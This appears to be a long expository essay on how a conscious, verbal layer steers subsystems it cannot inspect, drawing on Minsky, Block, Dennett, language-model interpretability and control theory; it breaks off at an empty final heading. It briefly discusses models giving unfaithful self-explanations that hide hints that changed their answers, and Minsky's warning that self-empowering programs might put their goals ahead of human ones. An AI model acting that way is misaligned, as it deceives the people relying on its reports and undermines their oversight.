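# How a Conscious, Verbal Layer Can Control Subsystems It Does Not Understand, and What This Means for Self-Explanation

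## The question and the terms it needs

People control many processes in their own bodies and minds that they cannot describe. For example, a woman reaches for a cup while talking to a friend. Once she decides to drink, her fingers automatically open to roughly the width of the cup before they touch it, and her grip tightens enough to lift it. She controls which cup she takes and can stop halfway if it turns out to be her friend's. She knows that she is reaching, and she knows where her hand is without looking. If her friend asks, she can say that she reached because she was thirsty, but she can only guess how her fingers opened to the right width, and her guess would be no better than his.

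Her speech works the same way. English speakers say "cute old purple house", not "purple old cute house". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives this as an example of an ability that most speakers have without being aware of it. She chose to mention the house but did not work out the order of the adjectives.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought the whole mind works like this, with a conscious part that resembles a driver who knows how to use the wheel and pedals but knows little about the engine. If he was right, we need to explain how the part of a mind that talks and deliberates can control parts it cannot inspect, and how far we should trust what it says about them. The same questions now arise for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which produce explanations of their own answers when asked.

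### What a subsystem does, how it does it and when it fails

A subsystem is a part of a system that does a specialised job, such as balancing the body or adding numbers. It is opaque when the other parts have no access to its inner workings. They can still steer it, which means sending it signals that move its behaviour towards a goal. Its interface is the fixed set of signals through which they use it. For the woman with the cup, the interface to her arm is something like an intention to grasp that thing there, with no signal for a single muscle fibre.

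She knows the arm's effects, for instance that her hand closes on the cup when she means to grasp it, but not its mechanism, the steps by which an intention becomes a pattern of muscle contractions. She also knows some of the ways it can fail, such as that a wet glass slips or that an arm she has slept on will not do what she wants. A representation like hers, which covers what a subsystem does when signalled but not how it does it, is a simplified model.

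Someone who knew only a subsystem's effects could steer it well until it broke down, so steering eventually requires knowing about its failures too. An example is anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own deficits, which Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, counts among the clinical distortions of self-knowledge. A patient who does not know that an arm is paralysed may go on making plans that need it. Healthy people are better placed to notice failures. Psychologists have had much success with confidence judgements, in which people say how good they think one of their decisions was, and people can make these judgements without knowing how they reached the decision.

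Explaining a system requires knowledge of its mechanism, but steering it seems not to. A physiologist may know the muscles of the hand in detail and still play the piano badly, while a good pianist may know nothing about them. Knowing the mechanism does help someone who steers to make repairs and to deal with failures nobody has seen before, but whether steering requires that knowledge is an open question.

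### The accessible layer

The claim that the woman's conscious mind does the steering is ambiguous, because "conscious" can mean two things. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) distinguishes them. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to taste the coffee. A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for rational control of action, and for rational control of speech. *In Praise of Poise* (Stoljar) explains that "poised" expresses a disposition, so a content can qualify while nobody is using it. Block gives the speech condition the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, but he considers speech often the best practical guide to access consciousness.

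Blindsight illustrates a lack of access. Damage to the primary visual cortex typically leaves a patient with a blind area in the visual field. If an experimenter flashes a vertical line there, the patient reports seeing nothing. Yet some patients can reliably guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal when asked. They can also shape a hand to fit an object that they say they cannot see. So the brain holds information about the object that affects behaviour, but the patient cannot reason from it or bring it up unprompted. In a much-repeated example, a thirsty patient fails to reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Block points out that this example takes some poetic licence, since blindsight is probably too coarse to pick out a glass.

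Blindsight patients plausibly lack both experience and access, so Block needed other cases to separate the two. In one, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On Block's reading, she experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. For access without experience, he imagined a "superblindsight" patient who knows there is a line because the thought simply occurs to him, without any visual experience of it. Philosophers dispute whether such cases ever occur.

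The argument about steering does not depend on that dispute, because it requires only access. The accessible layer of a system is the part whose contents the system can put into words, hold in mind and use in deliberate reasoning. This definition leaves open whether there is anything it is like to be the system, so the argument can apply to language models without settling that question. The layer is defined by its role and need not have a particular location. Block makes a similar point when he says that access depends on relations among the parts of a system, not on what goes on inside any one of them. Global workspace theory is one proposal about what fills the role. It holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once.

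### Persons and their parts

"She reached because she was thirsty" and "her motor system computed a path for the hand" are different kinds of explanation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named the difference in 1969. A personal explanation attributes wants, beliefs and abilities to the whole person, while a subpersonal one attributes work to some part. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the subpersonal kind with a 1974 model of working memory, which breaks the capacity for mental arithmetic down into a loop that rehearses speech-like sounds, a sketchpad for visual material and an executive that coordinates them. Some philosophers object that it is a mistake to talk about parts this way, because only a whole living being can decide or discriminate anything. Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things so much like guessing and deciding that stretching the words is warranted.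 On either view, the woman's "I was thirsty" can be true without describing the mechanism. Likewise, any self-explanation, meaning a statement in which a system claims to say why or how it did something, may be right about the reasons even if it leaves out the mechanism or gets it wrong.

### How a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. (These are stages of processing and have nothing to do with the accessible layer, which is a role.) The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. Each layer adds to the vector it receives instead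 of replacing it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the step is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

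Researchers can read these numbers or change them. They often read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to pick out one property from activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. According to *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), probing the full residual stream tends to detect that a quantity is present but does not show what role it plays in the computation. Finding the role takes an intervention, a deliberate change to the internal state. In a simple example from Lincroft and colleagues, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with "Paris", and saves the activation at one layer and token. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", which it would normally continue with "Rome", and puts the saved activation in the corresponding place. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation was enough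 to change the answer. A change at one layer can have this effect because the residual stream carries it forward to every later layer, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains.

An intervention can succeed even when the researcher has no good explanation of the state it changes. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss a method that turns an activation into an English description and the description back into an activation. In one experiment, a model was writing a couplet, and the description of its state at the line break mentioned an intention to end on "rabbit". The experimenters changed the word to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations and used the difference between them to alter the model's state. The line then ended on "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description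 can contain enough information to identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does. If so, outside experimenters are sometimes like the woman with the cup, knowing little more than what follows when they send the signal.

Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. These steps are ordinary output tokens, and they become input for the tokens that follow. They are hard to assess as explanations because they can help the model reach the answer as well as describe how it got there.

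### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces its audience, and faithful if it matches the process that produced the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on distinguishing the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it. They think this may be the worst case, worse than an explanation the judge would distrust.

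Asking people whether an explanation is good measures only its plausibility, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because they would trust the cases where the highlights looked sensible, but they would learn nothing true about what the model relied on.

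Barez and colleagues turn faithfulness into testable conditions on a chain of thought. Each step should matter, so a step fails the test if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion should also depend on the steps. Suppose the triangle prompt contains the false hint that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32, and the model changes its answer to 32 cm without mentioning the hint. Then the geometry it wrote down was not the real reason for its answer. The chain should also be complete, which they define as disclosing all the critical causes. They add soundness, which fits the list less well because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. They say themselves that soundness is not a strict requirement.

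We cannot demand a complete explanation, because every explanation is an approximation and loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues likewise do not require a chain of thought to describe every internal computation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) goes further and distinguishes incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, because a chain of thought may omit a real influence and still be right about the others. On that view, an explanation is detailed enough if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction.

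### Privileged access

You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to go by your face, your words or a measurement. Philosophers call this privileged access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* separates the idea that knowledge of one's own mind is especially secure from the idea that one gets it by a method nobody else can use. The second could be true without the first, because a private method might be unreliable.

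Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) propose a strict definition of privileged access for language models in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. A model has privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity because its internal states encode it, and an observer who sees only the model's input and output text cannot. They illustrate what this excludes with sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. One group of researchers found that a model could correctly report its own temperature after writing a sentence, which looked like introspection. Another group then asked for "crazy" and "factual" sentences. The model generally reported a high temperature after the crazy ones and a low one after the factual ones, whatever the real setting was. A different model guessed just as well from the same text, so even a correct self-report rested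 on evidence that anyone could read.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that models have any such access to their own processing. They argue that a model generates its self-explanation by the same process as its answer, and without information about that process. However, attention lets each token draw on the residual streams of earlier tokens, so a model explaining an answer it has just given could use some of the activations behind that answer. Access to those activations is still less than access to the operations that produced them, and only experiments can show whether models use even the activations when they explain themselves.

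### Two claims

Minsky's picture of the driver contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that steering does not require modelling the mechanism. If so, an accessible layer could move a subsystem towards a goal with an interface, a simplified model and some sense of when things are going wrong. Evidence against this claim would be a task in which control succeeds only if the controller also represents the subsystem's inner workings.

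The other claim is that a system which steers in this way cannot fully explain itself. Here, "fully" means that the system can give a faithful account of the causally important steps from its own accessible layer, without outside instruments. This is a fairer standard than a report of every internal step, which no system could meet and which would make the claim not worth testing.

The second claim does not follow from the first. Even if a system can steer a mechanism without a model of it, the system might have acquired one for some other purpose. The inference also requires that no information about the mechanism reaches the accessible layer by another route, and this premise needs evidence most. Books are one such route. The woman could read about motor control and then explain her reach rather well, but her friend could read the same book and explain it equally well.

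## Minsky's argument that we drive our minds without knowing how they work

The comparison with driving comes from Minsky's *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984). Vinge's characters control computers with something like magic spells, and Minsky thought people control their own minds in much the same way. He adapted the passage for *Consciousness*, section 6.1 of *The Society of Mind* (1986), a book that treats the mind as a huge collection of simple parts he called agents. In 1990 he returned to the subject in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, an essay on the limits of neural networks and rule-based programs.

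The comparison with driving describes how conscious thought uses the rest of the mind. Minsky also argues that a mind made of specialised parts could hardly work any other way.

### Signals and icons

When a driver presses the accelerator, the pedal only sets the engine to work, and the engine moves the car. Minsky called such acts "signals" because their consequences are merely assigned to them and do not follow from the acts themselves. A car's designer could have made the pedal steer and the wheel control the speed. A person can therefore know everything about using the pedal without learning how the engine works. Drivers who switch from a petrol car to an electric one press the same pedal and get much the same result from a very different machine.

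To use signals well, people also need some idea of what each one is for. In the afterword, Minsky imagines that an architect invents a new way of getting from one place to another that looks nothing like a door. If the architect adds a rectangular frame, a knob or an EXIT sign, every visitor will know what to do with it. The decoration misleads visitors about the mechanism, since there is no hinged slab in the wall, but it correctly shows them the use. Minsky says all icons work this way, by showing people how they can use a thing in terms they already know. Alan Kay's group at Xerox and later Steve Jobs's at Apple had built personal computers around such icons. Other programmers had less success with icons meant to show how a program worked, perhaps because it is hard to decide how much lower-level detail to include.

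Minsky then describes consciousness as the parts of the mind "most specialized for knowing how to use other systems". This describes access rather than experience, so it fits the accessible layer. The icons are that layer's simplified models, and the signals make up its interface.

### Turning while walking

Minsky's main example is how a walker changes direction. Before the turn begins, she tips her body towards the inside and starts to fall that way, then catches herself on the next step, which leaves her moving in a new direction. If she only took a longer step on one side, much as a rower turns a boat by pulling harder on one side, she would topple towards the outside of the turn.

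The lean has to suit the speed and the curve. In a steady turn, elementary mechanics gives

$$\tan\theta = \frac{v^2}{gr}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of lean from the vertical, $v$ the speed, $r$ the radius of the curve and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second on a curve with a radius of 2 metres, the lean is just under six degrees. Walkers get it about right without having heard of the formula, while coordinating hundreds of muscles, bones and joints. According to Minsky, all that the conscious mind has to contribute is "Go that way!"

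The example is good evidence that people can steer their walking without being able to describe how they do it. But some part of the nervous system may well have a detailed model of the legs that never reaches the conscious, verbal layer, so the example does not show that the brain lacks such a model.

Minsky thinks the same holds for thought. People asked how they solved a hard problem tend to say things like "It came to me". But he picked cases in which the answer arrives suddenly. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 in her head can often say that she added 60 and 42, but not how she retrieved either number. So how much people can report about their thinking seems to vary with the task.

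The observation about the body is much older than Minsky. *Part IV. CONSCIOUSNESS*, a 2005 draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that we are conscious of the body obeying the will, but that how it does so must "for ever escape our most diligent enquiry". Minsky rejects the "for ever" because instruments can now detect brain activity that starts before a limb moves.

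### Why it could hardly be otherwise

Minsky writes that "it scarcely could be otherwise", and he has several reasons.

One of Minsky's arguments, in his 1990 essay, is that specialised parts of the mind develop private representations. Each agency, his word for a group of agents that do a job together, comes to encode information in a way that suits its own work. Other agencies then can't make much sense of what happens inside it. They can only learn to exploit it, which the glossary of *The Society of Mind* defines as using its activity without understanding it.

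In *Internal Communication*, section 6.12 of the same book, Minsky argues that translation between small agencies would fail because their "languages" have too few meanings, whereas human languages are hard to translate because each word has many. If one agency only keeps the body upright and another only recognises faces, nothing that happens in the first corresponds to anything in the second.

This argument is more convincing for two small agencies than for an agency and conscious thought, which can draw on a whole human language and can easily describe a thermostat, for example. Minsky answers that seeing a system's signals does not provide the theory needed to interpret them. In *In-Sight*, section 6.11, he says that biofeedback devices, which make bodily signals audible or visible, help people gain control but never lead them to understand the circuits. Scientists who recorded such signals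 did develop partial theories of walking, but he credits this to three centuries of mechanics and a century of control engineering. If he is right, private representations prevent the accessible layer from reading directly how a subsystem works, though someone who has learned the right theory could still explain it.

Another reason is that full detail would overwhelm whatever received it. Minsky compares the agencies that coordinate others to managers, who have to work from summaries of what their subordinates seem to do. Programmers follow a similar policy called information hiding. The draft chapter quotes Patrick Hayes, who imagines that if we were conscious of how we produce speech, just thinking of a name would take skill and effort, like playing an enormous organ.

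Another example in the draft chapter shows that a summary can also leave out too much. Minsky imagines an "A-brain" connected to the senses and muscles, and a "B-brain" connected only to the A-brain. The B-brain can help without any expertise in what the A-brain is doing. For example, if a man who has mislaid his glasses keeps searching the same shelf, the B-brain can detect the repetition and interrupt it. But the same rule could kill him if it interrupted him while he was crossing a road, because walking is also repetitive. To avoid this, the B-brain has to represent the crossing as a single extended act, or as progress towards the far side. This requires it to represent the purpose of the walking but not the mechanics.

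The argument from overload shows that no manager could take in everything all the time, but it does not rule out looking up selected details when they matter. Minsky's fictional computer HAL does this by storing snapshots of its entire state and consulting them when something goes wrong. Interpreting the snapshots is so tedious that HAL does it only in emergencies, but it could still explain its mistakes far better than a person can. So a mind could be built to inspect its own workings, though this would take extra work.

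Minsky's remaining reason is what he calls the "Problem of Opacity" in the 1990 essay. The knowledge in a neural network lies in its numerical coefficients, and he says that nothing outside the network has access to it. He allows that another system could in principle test hypotheses about the network until it had an accurate model, but asks what use that model would be if it merely repeated the original. This is a fair point about an exact copy, which would be as hard to understand as the original. But many models are simpler than an exact copy and explain more than a bare list of effects. A car's wiring diagram, for example, omits nearly everything about the car and still shows how the lights work.

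Minsky wrote that his points about specialisation and overload suggest, but do not prove, that large reasoning systems can work without full connections between their parts. His reasons make it likely, though not inevitable, that the accessible layer of a large mind will have little information about its mechanisms.

### Self-models made from the outside

If agencies cannot read one another, they need another way to predict each other's behaviour. In the 1990 essay, Minsky suggests that some agencies learn models of what others do, mostly by generalising from outside observation, "as though they were like miniature scientists". He adds that they may also get some information through direct channels into the other networks. He says little about this possibility, but it matters for self-explanation because, if such channels exist and reach the accessible layer, people could have privileged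 access to some of their own mechanisms.

Minsky doubted that people know much about how their own minds work. In the afterword he proposes that what we call insight into ourselves is really "figuring-out", done the same way we figure out other things. *Chapter §9. The Self*, another 2005 draft for *The Emotion Machine*, has a character who knows that people often have better models of their friends than of themselves. That would be surprising if people could look directly at the causes of their own behaviour.

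Minsky uses "model" to mean a simplified representation that helps someone answer some questions about a more complex thing. In his example, a woman called Joan has a model of herself with two parts, a body and a mind. She can use it to say that she has a mind, but she can't say where her mind is unless the model also links the mind to the head. Minsky thinks Joan will call a decision conscious if she has a good model of how she made it. If she doesn't, she may say that she used her free will, which he translates as "I have no good theory of what made me do that." Such models don't have to be correct, but he expects them to disappear if they are never useful.

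### Repairs and wishes

Minsky allows that knowing how something works helps when it breaks or when one wants to adapt it to a new purpose. A person with an injured leg may start to theorise about walking for the first time, and work out that turning left means pushing against something on the right. Likewise, people stuck on a hard problem may begin to ask why they cannot concentrate. Minsky finds it paradoxical that they feel confused when they are closer than usual to understanding their own minds. Even then, he thinks, they mostly go on using signs and discover little about the processes underneath.

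So the claim that steering does not require a model of the mechanism is strongest for healthy bodies in familiar conditions.

In the afterword, Minsky also expected that people would one day state what they wanted and leave "intention-understanding programs" to write the code, which is roughly how many programmers now use language models. He thought this dangerous because the more methods we let a servant choose from, the more ways it has to misinterpret our goals, and we may find out too late. He cites the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw, stories in which wishes go wrong. A better way of stating wishes would not remove the danger, because our goals are ambiguous. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to make themselves more powerful, since a slight accident of careless design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

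Minsky does not say why it is usually safe to delegate to our own legs if delegating to something we do not understand is so dangerous, but his point about the range of methods suggests an answer. Evolution and years of practice have left the legs with few ways of carrying out "Go that way!", and nearly all of them are acceptable. A program that can act on the world in thousands of ways has no such history. So people's ability to manage their bodies by signals is little reason to think that they can safely manage powerful machines the same way.

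### Is there a little man at the controls?

In the afterword, Minsky describes the conscious parts of us as sitting at "mental computer-terminals" and picking names from menus. If those parts can read the menus and want things, he has only put a smaller person, which philosophers call a homunculus, inside the person. The Principia Cybernetica Web makes this objection to any picture of the mind as a control centre. It compares such a mind to an air traffic controller watching a radar screen, and argues that we would then have to explain how the controller reasons, which is what we wanted to explain about the person.

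Minsky knew the objection and, in his 2005 chapter on consciousness, used it against the image of the mind as a theatre, which Dennett named the Cartesian Theater. He complains that this image leaves too much intelligence to the Joan who watches from the audience. He could have made the same complaint about a Joan who sits at a terminal.

Minsky's defence comes from Dennett, who wrote in *Brainstorms* (1978) that homunculi are harmless if each has less ability than the whole they explain. For Dennett, a team of narrow, ignorant homunculi that together produced intelligent behaviour would be progress. Some of Minsky's agents meet this standard. In *Communication Among Agents*, section 21.4 of *The Society of Mind*, the agent Get only turns on two other agents, Find and Grasp, at the right time. The B-brain's rule against repetition is also simple enough to program. Minsky says much less about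 how the parts that talk and set goals work, so he has not fully explained the one who picks from the menu.

This is a gap in his theory of intelligence, but it barely weakens his argument about steering, which requires only that the part sending the signals not know how the mechanism works. A homunculus could be as clever as a person and still not know how the legs work, just as people don't.

Dennett developed the comparison with computers in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), borrowing the term "user illusion" from interface design. A computer screen shows files that the user can drag into folders, although nothing inside the machine looks like a folder. Dennett thinks our view of our own minds is similar, a simplified display that is useful but misleading about the machinery. But he denies that the display appears in any single place in the brain, so in his view there is no inner viewer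 to explain.

Steven Byrnes asks instead why the little man seems so real to us. In *The Active Self* (titled "The homunculus" until January 2026), a post in his series on intuitive self-models, he treats the inner controller as a concept in most people's models of themselves. People think of the Active Self as the root cause of whatever they do of their own free will, but not of what they blurt out, though the brain causes both. Byrnes compares the concept, with some hesitation, to a character in the film *Men in Black* whose face swings open to reveal a tiny alien at a console. His account fits Minsky's view that self-models can be useful and wrong, because it treats the feeling of being at the controls as part of the model rather than as evidence for a controller.

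### How signals get their effects

Nobody assigned effects to the signals in a brain the way an engineer connected the accelerator to the engine. Minsky's glossary describes two ways these effects could arise. Agents he calls nomes affect other agents in a way that depends mainly on genes. Polynemes learn from experience to arouse a different activity in each of several agencies.

Minsky gives an example in *Exploitation*, section 16.7. An agent called Thirst has to obtain a cup but has no information about what cups look like, so it cannot send a description to Find, the agent that searches. The visual agency, See, does have this information. Thirst therefore needs only two connections, one that makes See imagine a cup and one that turns on Find. Find can later turn on Get, which picks up whatever See is representing. If See has switched to another object in the meantime, Get picks up the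 wrong thing, a mistake Minsky says infants often make. He compares the arrangement to the request "Please pass the cup", which works because the listener already knows what a cup is.

Sometimes a mind has no direct connection to what it needs and has to find an indirect one. In *Emotion*, section 16.1, an agency called Work could use anger to keep sleep away but has no direct way to arouse anger. It discovers that imagining a rival, Professor Challenger, will arouse it. *Emotional Exploitation*, section 3.8 of *The Emotion Machine*, adds that with too little anger one drifts off again, and with too much one forgets what one was trying to do.

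These examples make it plausible that a simple signal can produce a complicated result, but they do less to explain how a mind finds the right signal. For biofeedback, Minsky says only that the nervous system "presumably" assembles a new control system and connects it to signals we can know about. One could therefore object that learning which signals work, and how strongly to send them, might gradually give the controller a model of the mechanism. A theorem in control theory, that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates, gives some reason to expect this.

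### Does usefulness explain accuracy?

Minsky holds that a self-model only has to be useful in enough situations. This explains why people can keep false self-models for a lifetime, but he says less about why some self-models are accurate.

Part of the answer may be that only some errors cause trouble. A woman who thinks her numb arm can hold a kettle will soon drop it and correct her model. But if she believes she chose her flat for the light, when it really reminded her of her grandmother's house, the mistake may never cause her any problems. If usefulness shapes self-models, they should be fairly accurate about what our subsystems do and when they fail, and much less reliable about mechanisms and causes.

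We can even favour a false model of ourselves because it is useful. In Minsky's draft chapter on the self, one character suggests that we like to believe in a single self because the belief hides goals we would rather not know about. Another thinks it saves us from trying to understand everything all the time. Almost any self-model is useful for something, so calling one useful explains little unless we say what it is useful for.

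The same chapter gives an example with a clear purpose, getting a car to start. The owner may have to think about mechanical parts if the key is stuck, electrical circuits if there is no spark, and fuel if the tank might be empty. Each of these models covers only part of the car, but it has to be right about that part or the car will not start. People may understand their own mechanisms best where they have had to repair them, as the patient with the injured leg did when she learned to turn again.

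## Mathematical results on whether control requires a model

Minsky's driver controls a car without knowing how its engine works, which a well-known theorem seems to rule out. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that anyone who builds a successful regulator has built a model of the thing it regulates, whether they meant to or not. A regulator is anything that holds an outcome steady, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower. Conant and Ashby also applied their result to the brain, and wrote that there could no longer be any question about whether it models its environment.

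If they were right, steering might require a model of the mechanism after all. Whether it does depends on what "model" means in the theorem and what the model represents.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbance, D, is whatever varies from shot to shot, such as the wind and the angle of the bird. S is the resulting state of the bird and the gun, R is the response in the hunter's brain, and Z is the outcome, which S and R determine together. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

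$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

which is low when the outcomes are concentrated on a few possibilities. With logarithms to base 2, a hunter who hits half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one who always hits has an entropy of 0. So does one who always misses, because entropy measures only how consistent the outcomes are.

The theorem is that the simplest regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes responds to each state of the system in one fixed way, so there is a mapping from S to R. If a regulator's responses to the same state sometimes led to one outcome and sometimes to another, it could lower the entropy by always choosing a response that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that have different outcomes. It might still mix responses that have the same outcome, but this doesn't reduce the entropy, so the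 simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them.

Conant and Ashby call the mapping a model, but a mapping can discard almost everything about the system. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and no regulator could be simpler. It has one response to each location of the hole, because its response is always the same. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this makes it a model of the hole's location, although it contains no information about where the hole is.

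The theorem is also narrower than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators may not be models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to infer. A regulator that simply copied its input would count as a model.

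### Two repairs

Wentworth then looks for conditions under which a regulator does have to contain a model. In his version, the regulator receives information in two rounds, and has to store what it learns in the first until it learns its task in the second. For example, a ship's navigator might note down what the morning's readings show before the captain decides whether to head for port, look for fish or avoid a storm. If storage is limited, the note should be as short as possible. But if the range of possible tasks is wide enough, the note has to distinguish between any two views of the ship's situation that could call for different actions. Wentworth proves that the shortest note that still allows the best decisions encodes exactly the probabilities the navigator should assign to each possible situation.

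This is a model in a much stronger sense than a fixed putter is. The navigator needs it because she has to prepare for many possible tasks. If she had only one, she could write down much less. Still, it models the system's current state, and the proof does not require her to record how the system reached that state.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model but changes what having one means. It defines a good regulator as an agent that, from some starting conditions, keeps things within acceptable bounds forever. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as it acts and senses. These beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator, and the theorem allows us to say it believes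 that the door is, and will remain, in an acceptable state. It never has to revise this belief, as a detective would with each new clue. Conant and Ashby had advised designers to start by building a model, since one would be needed, but Virgo and colleagues see no reason to do so.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more demanding result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in the mid-1970s. Sontag (2003), in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, calls it a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions. The principle concerns a plant, a controller and an exosystem. The plant is the machinery under control, and the controller sends signals to it. The exosystem is an outside source that generates both the target the plant should follow and the disturbances that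 push it off course. In a car with cruise control, the engine and wheels are part of the plant, and the exosystem generates the chosen speed and the slope of the road.

The internal model principle applies to controllers that reduce the error to exactly zero and would keep doing so if the plant's properties changed somewhat. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states that such a controller must receive feedback about its error and contain a model of the exosystem. He illustrates this with Mark Twain, who learned as an apprentice pilot on the Mississippi to steer by the shape of the river in his head. The pilot has a model of the river, which the boat has to follow, but the principle does not require him to have a model of the boat's engine.

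The controller does need some knowledge of the plant, though. According to *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014), the designer must build a model of the exosystem into the controller and make sure that the controller and plant together are stable. The second task depends on the plant, but it can require little knowledge of it, as a small example shows.

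### Controlling a subsystem without knowing its gain

Suppose that a subsystem turns a signal $u$ into an output $y$ according to

$$y = gu + d$$

where $g$ is the gain, or how strongly the output responds to the signal, and $d$ is a constant disturbance. The controller wants $y$ to equal a target $r$. It knows neither $g$ nor $d$, but it can observe the error, $r - y$. At each step it adds a fraction $k$ of the error to its signal:

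$$u_{\text{next}} = u + k(r - y)$$

If $e$ is the current error, the new signal raises the output by $gke$, so the next error is

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1 - gk)\,e$$

Let $g = 2$, $d = 5$, $r = 20$ and $k = 0.3$, and let $u$ start at 0. The output starts at 5, so the first error is 15. Each later error is 0.4 times the one before, so the next three are 6, 2.4 and 0.96. The signal $u$ approaches 7.5, the value that makes the output exactly 20, although the controller never calculates that value.

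If $g$ is $-2$ instead, the controller pushes the wrong way, and each error is 1.6 times the last, going from 15 to 24 to 38.4. Drivers can have the same problem when they first reverse with a trailer, because the trailer swings the opposite way from what they expect and steering harder makes it worse. Errors also grow if the gain is too high. With $g = 7$, they alternate in sign, going from 15 to $-16.5$ to 18.15.

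The errors shrink whenever $gk$ lies between 0 and 2. With $k = 0.3$, this covers every gain between 0 and about 6.67. The controller therefore needs only the sign of the gain and an upper bound on it. It has no information about whether the subsystem is a heater, a motor or a muscle. Even an engineer who knew that $g$ was exactly 2 would know only how the subsystem responds to a signal.

The internal model in this example, which is easy to overlook, is the controller's ability to keep producing a constant signal when the error is zero. This matches the exosystem, whose target and disturbance are also constant. If the controller instead set each new signal to $k$ times the current error, without adding it to the old signal, the error would settle at 9.375 rather than zero. Engineers call the original rule, which adds to the old signal, integral control. *Regulation without calibration* (2025)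 describes it as the clearest success of regulation theory and notes that it requires no calibration.

A different disturbance requires a different model. If $d$ rises by 1 at every step, the controller is always correcting for a disturbance that has since grown, and with $g = 2$ the output settles about 1.67 above the target. To remove this error, the controller would have to contain something that can generate steady growth, but it would still not need a description of the subsystem.

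Knowing more does improve performance. A controller that knew both $g$ and $d$ could set $u$ to 7.5 at once and avoid the early errors. Conant and Ashby called control by error "primitive" for this reason, and gave the example of a cow in a stream of icy air. If the cow could react only to its blood temperature, its blood would have to cool before it responded. Instead, its skin detects the cold air and its body produces more heat in advance. *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) points out that the internal model principle guarantees that the error eventually vanishes, but guarantees little about what happens before then. With $g = 6$, for instance, our controller succeeds only after errors of 15, $-12$, 9.6 and $-7.68$. Swings like these would be tolerable in a heating system, but they would make a hand spill a full cup.

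Thobani doubts that even this principle is about models in the ordinary sense. In his view, a real model makes predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. He shows that a bicycle's suspension spring can satisfy the principle's conditions, because its length mirrors the height of the ground under the wheel. But the spring cannot predict the ground ahead, and nothing uses its length to make predictions. If he is right about what a model is, the principle does not show that an intelligent agent needs one.

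### What agents with many goals must have learned

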